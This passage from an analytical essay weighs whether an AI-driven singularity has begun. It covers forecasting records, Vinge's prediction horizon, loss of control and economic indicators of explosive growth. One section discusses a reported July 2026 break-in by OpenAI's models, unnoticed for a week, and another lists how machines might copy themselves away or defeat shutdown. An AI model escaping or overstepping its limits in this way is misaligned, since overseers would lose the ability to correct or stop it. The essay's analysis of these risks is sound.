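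The case for a loop is that today's models help to build better models, which will help more. METR saw no shortage of ideas, computing or data that would stop this within twelve months, though it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times and isn't confident. Jack Clark's essay in May made a similar case from the trend in what AI can do. According to the investors' news feed Futu, he said that month that there was a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement (by which he means roughly the fourth stage) by the end of 2028.

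On the other reading, AI is a better tool. The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft speaks of tools making tools. Smiths used hammers to make better hammers, and engineers use today's chips to design tomorrow's. People have been part of such loops for centuries, and most of the loops never accelerated out of control. What METR heard at Anthropic fits this reading quite well: AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and its fully independent contributions are still the smaller part, though there are signs that they will soon matter more.

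A single doubling in speed can't decide between the two, because it doesn't show whether the next doubling will be easier or harder.

Experts disagreed along similar lines before most of these figures existed. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025 and published the findings in January 2026 as *When AI Builds AI*. The participants' assumptions about research differed so much that new data might not resolve their disagreement. Someone who expects an explosion and someone who expects a bottleneck can both predict that AI will write more and more of the code for a while. The disagreement has continued over the past year, with METR's report alarming people who were already worried and giving sceptics a list of caveats.

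In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. Most expected AI to go from assistant to independent developer, but disagreed about what would happen next. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who see more of the evidence but also have more reason to believe in their products. Despite the doubts about explosive growth, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

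People still decide what the companies work on, come up with most of the main ideas, allocate computing, judge whether results are real, and decide whether to release a model. They also fix much of what agents produce. AI has clearly reached the first stage and is some way into the second, where it completes many jobs that would take a person a few hours but few that would take a week. It has barely started the third.

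It may not take long. In another of OpenAI's surveys, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. One pretraining researcher claimed to still be better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

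## Whether the future can still be predicted and events reversed

If AI comes to choose the research as well as carry it out, anyone forecasting technology will have to guess what minds better than their own will decide. Vinge, who met this problem as a fiction writer, thought nobody could do it. A novelist can write about somebody richer or braver than the novelist, but can't give a character a cleverer plan than the novelist can think of. The novelist can make the character look quick by spending a month on a plan that the character makes in a second, and can arrange the plot so that the plan works, but the ideas are still the novelist's. Forecasters are also limited to what they can think of, and they can't make events fit their predictions.

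Vinge wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that science-fiction writers who tried to work out where technology would lead had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". In a later version, he added that writers of space adventures have a "bag of tricks" for getting around the wall. They explain why superhuman machines are impossible or keep them far from the plot.

### How much of the future disappears

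The wall could hide more or less of the future:

- Details. People can't say what the greater mind will do next. Anyone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program does.
- Broad outcomes. People can't even say how things will turn out. Chess isn't unpredictable in this way, because a weak player who faces a strong program can be nearly certain of losing.
- Distance. People can still foresee things, but not as far ahead. Suppose someone can see ten years' worth of progress ahead at the usual pace. If progress doubles in speed, all of it arrives within five years, and if progress goes ten times as fast, it arrives within one.

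Once machines are better than people at something, people almost inevitably lose the ability to predict the details, but this matters little. It happened in chess in the late 1990s, and history went on as before. Losing the ability to predict broad outcomes would be far more serious, and Vinge's claim that this would happen is the one his critics attacked most.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea of the singularity, and Vinge replied to each. Hanson had argued that a creature with a human level of understanding could understand higher minds in a general way, if slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer and retreated to a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind and "less knowable" than in the past. His intuition still favoured the stronger version, but he had come to find it plausible that the conscious part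 of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's and would draw on extraordinarily good intuition. People could imagine a good deal about such a mind.

The debate continued on a mailing list, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserve some of the posts. Hal Finney took up the comparison of people with insects. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it flies away from any large animal, which often helps it escape a person with a net. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds. This is a good argument against complete unpredictability, but it isn't very reassuring, because butterflies acquired their rule through millions of years of natural selection and people would have had no such preparation for a new kind of mind.

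Vinge himself made a broad prediction that came true. In his 1998 reply, he said one sign that the singularity was on its way would be engineers of very large systems turning from fully specified programs to unpredictable, biological methods. He thought that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe in biological terms. In 2012, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field moved to systems that engineers train instead of programming line by line. His success shows that someone could foresee the general direction of AI well over a decade ahead, but it doesn't refute his own argument, because nothing superhuman was shaping events at the time.

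Anyone who makes a claim about a horizon also has to specify whose horizon it is. Michael Lorrey argued on the mailing list that people with better tools see further, so the singularity would always stay ahead of them. Damien Sullivan argued that it was already behind them, because no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 and companies had therefore long exceeded what any one mind could grasp. The fairest choice is probably the best human forecasters with whatever tools they have, which now include AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public once ranked second on ForecastBench, a test of predictions, behind only "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. By October 2025 AI models had pushed the public down to 22nd, though they still trailed the best people. So AI may extend people's foresight in some ways while shortening it in others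 by speeding up events.

### Crossing a horizon without noticing

The Week reports that Bostrom thinks it may be impossible to know exactly when we have crossed into the singularity, just as someone falling into a black hole notices nothing at the event horizon. This description of the fall is accurate at least for a very large black hole, where gravity at the horizon pulls almost equally on the traveller's head and feet. The horizon's position also depends on what will fall in later, so no local measurement could reveal it to the traveller.

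The comparison to a black hole's event horizon fits the loss of control better than the loss of prediction. A traveller who crosses the horizon doesn't suddenly lose sight of everything, but can no longer turn back. So Altman's 2025 line about the event horizon, taken literally, is a much larger claim than anything else in his essay.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter asks what an intelligence explosion would look like to those taking part and to those watching. He imagines a society of software minds whose computers keep getting faster. If the minds turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, outsiders can at first record what happens and study it in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind and eventually can measure only crude physical quantities. They might learn nothing even from a complete recording, because perfectly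 compressed information looks exactly like random noise. If the minds instead turn more and more matter into computers, outsiders will notice, because they will have to compete for resources or flee.

The explosion may be just as hard to detect from inside. If the minds and their surroundings speed up equally, nothing seems to them to change. They would notice the speed-up only if they could observe the outside world, which would appear to slow down. If the speed-up were hyperbolic, an endless life inside would fit into a finite time outside. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable, and asks whether one has really happened if nobody inside or outside experiences it.

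His invisible explosion requires everything to speed up together, which isn't happening now. Claude and Alpöge needed about six weeks for a proof that people had sought since 1859, but a pregnancy, a harvest or a murder trial takes about as long as it ever did, and this contrast makes the change visible. Finney expected a "social shear", with ideas leaving the laboratories much faster than society could take them in. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice, and that this limit had long set the pace of growth. Axios now similarly argues that an explosion inside the labs could take far longer to transform daily life, because companies have to redesign how they work and governments have to develop expertise. The prediction horizon could therefore be months away in mathematics and decades away in house-building.

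A ship's crew would feel nothing as they crossed a black hole's horizon, but they could work out roughly where it was if they had measured the black hole's mass from a safe distance. Applying the same criterion to AI also requires evidence other than how things feel. One can compare old forecasts with what happened, and ask what it would take to stop AI development.

### How forecasts of AI have done

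Some long-range forecasts were good. In August 1992 the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge reports that most participants expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years (between 2002 and 2032). Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a second. If those estimates are right, the forecast was correct, because the fastest supercomputers passed both figures between 2008 and 2011.

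Forecasts of AI's abilities have been less accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI's progress, especially the superforecasters. Language models did much better than expected on tests of competition mathematics, academic knowledge and the reading of long texts. Superforecasters often do well by assuming that things will change about as fast as they usually have, and that assumption may have made their AI forecasts worse.

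Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was basically right for tests of AI research and advanced mathematics, and fairly close for tests of using a computer and fixing software. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Based on respondents' reasons, Epoch guesses that some failed to extend the existing trend and others expected companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores, both of which are ordinary mistakes that forecasters can learn from.

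The announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised nearly everyone. Zvi reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s when asked in July 2026, and in 2035 a week before the announcement. Thirty-five days before the announcement, Terence Tao said that the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050". Claude estimated the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later acknowledged that its biggest mistake was not considering why someone was asking.

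A few people made closer predictions. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet $200, at even odds, that there would be a proof by the end of 2026. In July a writer called Myk posted a story in which the hypothesis is proved on 21 November 2026, the day after the real announcement. But in the story the proof fits in a tweet and someone has overturned Gödel's theorems by February, so the close date looks more like luck than foresight.

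### Wrong in one direction, or unable to forecast

Forecasters can be wrong in two very different ways. Suppose that five forecasts of test scores are each 20 points too low. The forecaster can add 20 points next time and be right. Now suppose that the errors are −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40 points. On average they cancel out, so there is nothing to correct, and the next forecast will probably be far off in a direction nobody knows. Statisticians separate the two with the formula

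average squared error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the average error and variance measures how widely the errors scatter around it. In the first case the bias is 20 and the variance is zero. In the second the bias is zero and the variance is 800, so a typical error is about 28 points.

Forecasters can remove bias by correcting for their past mistakes. If minds greater than ours were making the future unpredictable, the variance of forecasts made the same distance ahead would still grow each year.

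So far, forecasts of AI have mostly erred by underestimating the speed of progress. The good results for 2025 suggest that people can correct this, but those forecasts were also easier to make because they covered about a year, while those in the 2022 tournament covered up to three.

Bias alone can't explain the errors in the crowd's forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis. In July, four months before the announcement, the crowd expected to wait at least 13 years, about 40 times the actual wait. A week before the announcement, it expected to wait more than eight years, over 400 times the actual wait. No fixed correction would have made both forecasts accurate.

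But there are explanations that don't involve superhuman minds. Zvi points out that many Metaculus users rarely update their forecasts, so the crowd's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. It is also hard to predict when a single problem will be solved, even when only people are working on it. Andrew Wiles worked in near secrecy for seven years before he announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and hardly anyone expected it. The public was still forecasting 2035 when Alpöge and Claude were nearly finished, largely because nobody had announced their progress.

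Secrecy of this kind could leave most people unable to foresee events even if no machine ever surpassed humans. That would be a serious problem for democracies, but it wouldn't be Vinge's horizon, because people inside the company could still foresee what was coming.

In December 2024 Yudkowsky told his readers to imagine that AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis and to feel the shock immediately, since the news was bound to come eventually. Someone who took that advice would have been right about the broad outcome without knowing the date or the method, much as a weak chess player knows that the program will win but not how.

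There is better evidence that people can't see as far ahead as they used to, at least in AI and mathematics. Before the proof, a prediction market gave a 5% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028. A week later it gave more than 50%. Zvi calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low. The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved some of their dates by about three years in less than three months. If one result or report can change expectations that much, people don't have a firm view of anything more than a year or two away in these fields. Marcus doesn't think we have lost the ability to predict the future, and the record supports him on broad outcomes.

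### What would make events irreversible

Many definitions of the singularity add that growth passes beyond human control. People could lose control in several ways:

- Technically, they would lose it if nobody could stop the machines even with everyone's agreement. The machines might copy themselves to places nobody knew about, or defeat every attempt to shut them down.
- Economically, they would lose it if stopping were possible but ruinous, because hospitals, banks and power grids no longer worked without AI.
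- Politically, they would lose it if stopping were possible and affordable, but nobody had the authority to make everyone do it at once.

Only technical loss of control strictly resembles an event horizon. The others are more like Hutter's spaceship close to a black hole, which could escape in principle but is doomed because its engines are too weak. He suggested in 2012 that a singularity might already be unavoidable, since the slow progress of climate talks showed how hard it is to resist technology and markets. He also thought that whether we have passed the point of no return depends partly on how much free will we attribute to people and society.

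Claims that humanity has passed this threshold are hard to check. In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that humanity had passed it in 1996, because he believed the world already had enough resources to build a superhuman mind. Nearly thirty years later, it is still unclear what observation would have proved him right or wrong at the time.

Economic dependence alone isn't enough to show that the singularity has begun. No modern country could give up electricity without a catastrophe, yet people don't usually say that electrification started the singularity. Knowledge is irreversible too, since mathematicians can't forget a proof and engineers who switched off every AI system would still know how to build another. Dependence matters for this criterion only if the thing people can't give up also decides what happens next.

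### Whether people could still switch it off

People disagree about what the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models shows about control. Marcus calls the incident "a drill", because a person at OpenAI launched it and ordinary safeguards would have prevented it. Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping would be one part of a singularity, but that these models were still trying to finish a task people had given them. Sidley, one of the two South African experts in van Rooyen's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), says the incident "cuts both ways", since nobody noticed it for a week.

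These readings are compatible. OpenAI still had the power to stop its models, as Jackson says, but couldn't use it until it knew something was wrong. Marcus is probably right about the safeguards, but people can lose control of a machine by leaving safeguards off as well as by being outwitted. The delay is the most worrying part, because the faster AI works, the more it can do in a week.

Marcus's claim that "we" can still switch the machines off is largely true as far as the machines are concerned. The most capable models run in huge data centres, which need electricity and staff. Nobody could recall every copy of the publicly downloadable models, but those copies also need computers and wouldn't improve by themselves. The Week quotes the technology executive Robert Szczerba, who finds no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control.

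No single "we" decides whether to stop. Suppose two companies can each stop or carry on, and each gets a score for the result. If both stop, each gets 3. If both carry on, each gets 1, because the race is dangerous. If only one carries on, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever its rival does, a company does better by carrying on, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. So both carry on and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. What Marcus calls greed may be no more than this incentive, which would also lead decent people to carry on if they expected their rivals to.

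Vinge thought competition would also defeat attempts to build safe rules into a machine. Rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than a machine without them, so people would favour the more dangerous version. In his 1998 reply, he imagined two countries racing to build superhuman military minds, each convinced that whoever came first would win for good and taking bigger risks as the race neared its end.

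A government can change companies' incentives, for example by punishing a company that carries on developing AI when the others stop. Sidley doubts that regulation will stop AI now. In July, according to Shivam, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked governments to prepare tools for slowing the most advanced AI in case that became necessary. They evidently believed that such tools could work and that governments didn't have enough of them yet. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google executive quoted by Axios, says that democracies, economies and legal systems weren't built to absorb AI at this speed.

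Countries have agreed to stop before. They phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although companies were making money from them. That was easier because substitutes were available, and there is no obvious substitute for advanced AI. But only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments would at least know where to start.

People could probably switch off the leading AI systems now and manage without them, because the economy did so a few years ago. It is much less certain that governments and companies would agree to this. Switching the systems off would also cause more disruption as people come to rely on AI. Programmers in METR's experiment were already reluctant to submit tasks that they might have to do without it, and a company that has stopped training junior staff can't replace its AI with experienced people at short notice. If dependence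 keeps growing like this, people may lose the ability to manage without AI and not notice, and this may happen well before any machine can resist being switched off.

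## Whether economic growth has broken from its past

Companies that can't operate without AI presumably get something valuable from it. If enough of them do, economic growth should rise sharply and stay high, as the economic criterion requires. Growth has jumped before, so present growth can be compared with those earlier jumps.

### Earlier jumps in growth

Von Foerster and Roodman each fitted one accelerating curve to history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) instead divides two million years of world output into eras, each with its own steady growth rate. In the version he prefers, a new era's economy can either compete with the old one or help it grow. The change from hunting to farming was abrupt because farmers took land from hunters, while the change to industry was gradual because industry improved farming, which freed workers for industry.

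| Era | Output doubles every | Yearly growth | Largest part of the economy from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 12% | 2020 |

The model differs from the historical estimates by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best-fitting single hyperbola. In a simpler version that adds the eras together, industry's doubling time is 15 years, close to the observed figure for the world economy.

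In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson calls both transitions singularities. Each made growth 60 to 250 times as fast, so he expects another to bring a doubling time of a week to a month. That range fits the 6.3-year doubling time better than the 15 years he quotes in the article, which would give three weeks to three months. If the change were as gradual as the industrial revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal, so any dispute about whether it had begun would be short.

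Two transitions are very little evidence, and Hanson (2000) says in the final version that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new era within a century. His preferred model has also overestimated growth since then. It implies that world output was growing by about 5.5% a year in 2020, halfway between the farming and industrial rates, but growth averaged less than 4% from 2000 to 2019.

In a short 2010 blog post on Bactra, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that the singularity was the industrial revolution and had ended by the close of 1918. In his view, the nineteenth century had everything people expect from a singularity. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, people's lives changed in disorienting ways, old limits of space and time disappeared, and vast inhuman systems that process information kept expanding. He identified those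 systems as markets and bureaucracies. DeLong, the economic historian whose output estimates Hanson used, has taken up the idea and divides the change into two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010.

If Shalizi is right, another singularity could take several generations, and no single year would stand out. In Hanson's simpler model, output doubled every 58 years between 1730 and 1903, or grew about 1.2% a year. That is slow by modern standards but many times faster than growth in the farming era. Someone living in 1800 could have been in the middle of a singularity and seen only slightly better harvests and a few new mills. Shalizi's list is too loose to date a new break, since much of it would also fit the spread of the internet. But he and Hanson both describe changes that left growth permanently higher, and a single year of high growth can't establish that.

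### Why it matters how easily machines replace workers

The economist William Nordhaus asked what would have to happen inside an economy for computers to cause such a jump in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He noted that the cost of computing had fallen by about half every year since 1940, but overall growth had hardly responded. People still need things software can't provide, such as food, and most production still needs workers, energy and materials.

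For Nordhaus, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to something when it gets cheaper. If it is above 1, they buy so much more of the cheaper thing that its share of their spending rises, and if it is below 1, that share falls.

Suppose computers make up 2% of spending and get 10% cheaper every year relative to everything else. Their share then changes by (elasticity − 1) × 10% a year. With an elasticity of 1.25, it grows by 2.5% a year and reaches 2.6% after a decade, which is close to what happened in the United States after 2000. With an elasticity of 0.8, it shrinks to about 1.6%. In that case computers matter less to the economy as they improve, and even free computing would add little to growth.

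The same applies to machines and workers. If machines replace workers easily, the economy comes to consist mostly of machines making better machines, and growth accelerates. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, machines that improve by 10% a year and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. Growth stayed unremarkable for decades, then became extremely fast after about 70 years. Workers' share of income fell almost to nothing, but their wages soared because total income grew faster than their share shrank.

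He derived six tests from this model and added one about what consumers buy.

| If a singularity were approaching | What Nordhaus found in the United States | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity would grow faster and faster | It grew 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, on a slight downward trend | No |
| Capital's share of income would rise towards 100% | It rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Yes |
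| Capital goods would get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | No |
| The capital stock would grow much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | No |
| Information capital would take over the capital stock | Intellectual property rose from 4.6% of it in 1990 to 6.4% in 2012, though computers' share fell | Yes |
| Wages would grow faster and faster | Growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | No |
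| Consumers would spend a growing share on whatever gets cheaper fastest | They spent a slightly smaller share | No |

In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches 80%. Nordhaus extended the trend in that share and estimated that it would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take twenty years. The trend in information capital gave an even later date. Nordhaus (2021), the published version, still concluded that the economic singularity was not near.

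Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that four of the six predicted trends had gone in the opposite direction, which is a worse failure than going the right way by too little. This is strong evidence that computers were not gradually taking over the whole economy in the way the model describes. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because the elasticity, or how easily machines can replace workers, can change. A machine that suddenly became able to do most jobs would replace workers far more easily than the computers of 1990 or 2010 did, and no one could have predicted this from the old data. For a singularity, Nordhaus wrote, AI would have to take on every human activity, including reading bedtime stories and changing flat tyres.

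### Stanford's twelve indicators

Nordhaus suggested that people keep running his tests. In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab began publishing AI indicators, including the Transformation Tracker, which revises his list, as the lab explains in *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026).

The lab kept three tests from Nordhaus's 2021 article: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock. It dropped how easily capital replaces labour and how much productivity growth the official accounts miss, because both are hard to measure. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because it is uncertain which way the ratio should move. Nordhaus expected it to rise as capital accumulated, but the lab thinks it would eventually fall because each machine would produce more and more. If the lab is right, one of the five failed tests Nordhaus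 reported was not evidence against a singularity.

The lab then added new indicators and rated all twelve. These are the ratings of 1 July 2026:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
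| Neutral | Growth in output, in output per hour and in total factor productivity (output that extra labour and capital don't explain); growth in energy use; capital's share along the supply chain, for electronics and for the highest-scoring industry |
| Contradictory | None |

To rate an indicator, the lab measures how it behaved up to 2019, usually from 1997, including how much it fluctuated. It then simulates many paths after 2019 in which the indicator merely fluctuates around its 2010 level. The lab rates the evidence as strong if the actual figure, averaged over a year, is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, mild if it is higher than 80%, and contradictory if it is in the bottom fifth.

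The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation", although six of the twelve indicators landed in the top fifth, where one would expect two or three by luck if nothing had changed since 2010. The indicators overlap, since three of the six concern software and computing equipment. More importantly, the lab compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so a trend that was under way before ChatGPT existed can get a strong rating just by continuing. According to the lab's notes, both strong ratings came about this way.

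The supply-chain figures are the most direct test of a runaway economy. They measure the share of spending on a product, such as a phone, that goes to owners of machines, buildings and patents instead of to workers, across all the suppliers involved. At 100%, machines would be making machines without human labour, which is the production loop in the 2026 feedback model of Davidson and his colleagues. The share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share for any industry was below its peak from earlier this century.

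### Why a rising capital share isn't enough

Capital's share of income is the only one of Nordhaus's tests that the economy has kept passing clearly. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, published by International Business Times in December 2026, reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of national income in the third quarter. If the share for the full year is also below half, it will be the first time since records began in 1929.

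However, capital's share measures how income is divided, so it can rise without the economy producing more. This happens if companies gain the power to charge higher prices or pay lower wages. The half of income that doesn't go to employees also includes what self-employed people earn, taxes on production and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Nordhaus warned that rising housing costs and measurement errors might explain much of the earlier increase.

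The timing also doesn't fit an AI explanation, since the capital share was already rising in 2000, more than two decades before anyone could have replaced office workers with a language model. In Nordhaus's simulation, a rising capital share comes with faster growth in productivity and wages. An increase in all three at once would be hard to explain without a technological cause.

### The latest American figures

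American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest pace in three years. The government had first estimated 3.4%. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) attributes the revision to consumer spending and business investment, much of it in AI. Spending on equipment rose at an annual rate of 21.8%.

At 4.3% a year the economy would double in about 16 years, which is normal for Hanson's industrial era. The 4.3% quarter followed two weak ones, at 2.1% and 2.2%, according to Zahn in *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated*. The three quarters average 2.9%. The 4.3% figure may change again on 23 December, because the upward revision to investment came largely from a new series of software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). When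 statisticians lower their estimate of software prices, the same spending counts as more software.

Much of AI's contribution to growth so far comes from building it. A data centre adds to output during construction, even if nobody ever uses it profitably. Its chips add little to American output if they are imported. Subtracting imports only removes foreign production already counted in the investment figures, although Zahn writes that chip imports probably held down the first estimate.

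Productivity is the better test, because it should rise when people use AI, not just when companies build it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years and is not evidence of a break from the past.

### Where programmers' gains get stuck

Programmers have had capable AI agents for longer than almost anyone, so their work is a good place to look for how faster work affects economic growth. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise, so the extra code wasn't obviously bad. But the developers knew the company was counting changes, and they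 could have doubled the number by splitting each change in two.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

Besides writing the code, somebody has to decide what to build, review it, test it and persuade a manager to ship it. The formula that Kwa applied to research at Anthropic gives a rough estimate of coding's share of this work. If 2.8 times as much coding yields 1.3 times as many releases, coding counts for about a quarter of what a release requires, since 2.8^0.25 is about 1.3. The extra releases raise living standards only if people use them, and people have limited time to try new software.

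These limits might loosen. AI can already review code, and companies may learn to reorganise around it, as factories did around electric motors. But other industries have similar limits, and most adopted AI later than software companies. A threefold increase in one kind of work can therefore be real even if national productivity growth stays at 2.1%.

### What investors expect

Financial markets might give earlier warning than output figures, because investors act on what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected explosive growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and would rather borrow, so lenders can charge more. Expecting AI to kill everyone would also raise rates, because people would have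 no reason to save.

A standard rule in economics puts this as

r = ρ + θg + δ,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their spending, and δ is the yearly chance that nobody will be left to spend anything. θ measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, someone twice as rich values it half as much.

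With ρ at 1% and growth at 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30%, the rate would be 31%. Investors are never that sure. If they saw a one-in-ten chance that growth would jump to 30% in five years' time, the same rule would raise the yearly return on a ten-year bond from 3% to about 3.8%. An even chance would raise it to 7.7%.

Long-term real rates were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or the markets were badly wrong. In their later paper, they supported the theory with data from four countries, where high real rates tended to come before years of faster growth, and with inflation forecasts from 89 countries. They admit that the simplest of these comparisons are only correlations.

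Real interest rates have since risen a great deal. The return on TIPS, American government bonds that compensate for inflation, is a real interest rate. The ten-year bond returned 1.843% a year at an auction in November 2025 (Enna, 2025, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*) and 2.438% in July 2026 (Tipswatch, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*). On 19 November it returned 2.903%, the highest at any auction of these bonds since July 2002, according to a German market report, *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

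Much besides beliefs about AI had changed when real interest rates rose. If only those beliefs had changed, an increase of one percentage point would be consistent with investors coming to see a little over a one in ten chance of explosive growth. But consumer prices were 3.8% higher in October than a year before, and investors were nearly certain that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate in December. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) links big jumps in real rates to President Trump's tariff announcement and the start of the war with Iran. AI companies also compete with other borrowers for the money to build data centres, which pushes rates up even if no lender believes in explosive growth. *US-Anleihen* (2026) reports that ten-year real rates reached their record of 4.41% in January 2000. That was near the peak of the dot-com boom, and no singularity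 followed.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looked at government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. They fell most around the releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Investors therefore seem to respond to AI progress, but rates moved in the opposite direction from the one Chow and colleagues predict.

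One explanation is that investors took the releases as bad news for growth, or as a sign that disaster was less likely. But rates could also have fallen even if investors expected faster growth. If most of the gains go to wealthy people who save a lot, their savings push rates down. Faster growth would also help the government pay its debts, which would make its bonds safer and let it pay less interest. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

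Before their study appeared, Nicholas Decker raised a different objection in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), which points out that growth can mean better things as well as more things. If a dollar will buy a cure for cancer in 2035, people may want to save more dollars now, and interest rates would fall. But Maresca (2025) finds that rates could rise well before any breakthrough, because households would want to own as much wealth as possible when AI arrives and would lend it only at high interest rates.

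Because theories disagree about how explosive growth would affect interest rates, rates are poor evidence of whether it has begun. They are a little better at ruling out a consensus among investors that it is coming soon. If investors generally gave even odds to 30% growth within five years, a real rate below 3% would be very hard to explain with the simple rule, though perhaps not with Decker's.

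### Thresholds set in advance

Several people have said how fast growth would have to be before they called it a break. The table compares their thresholds with growth in the third quarter.

| Who | Threshold | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 20% a year | 3.8 years |
| Davidson | World output grows by 30% a year | 2.6 years |
| Hanson | A new era like the last two | A week to a month |
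| For comparison: United States, third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% a year | 16 years |

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines explosive growth as 30% a year. It gives two reasons for taking the possibility seriously that don't depend on Roodman's curve. First, if AI can do workers' jobs, a shortage of labour won't slow the production loop. Second, growth has risen enormously over history for reasons nobody fully understands, so it would be rash to rule out another rise.

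The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the results of such models are too sensitive to a single parameter. If production no longer needs workers, output depends on capital raised to some power, α. If α is even slightly above 1, output accelerates towards infinity, and if it is slightly below, diminishing returns eventually slow growth. This is a good reason to doubt infinite output, but not 30% growth. If α is 0.95, the growth rate of capital falls by about 11% each time the capital stock grows tenfold, so an economy that started at 40% a year would still be growing at about 28% after it had become a thousand times larger. But α might not stay that close to 1, since land, energy and raw materials are also scarce.

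In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed a test to distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period, which takes growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year. People would then have several years of extraordinary growth as a warning. If output doubles in one year without an earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast. Christiano expected a slow takeoff. Neither kind of doubling has happened yet, and world output now takes more than twenty years to double.

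All these thresholds are far above anything a rich country normally achieves, so an ordinary boom can't meet them. The disadvantage is that a great deal could change before any of them is met. If growth settled at 8% a year, living standards would double every nine years. Most people would call that a break with the past, but it would meet none of the conditions in the table.

### Whether the economy would respond too late

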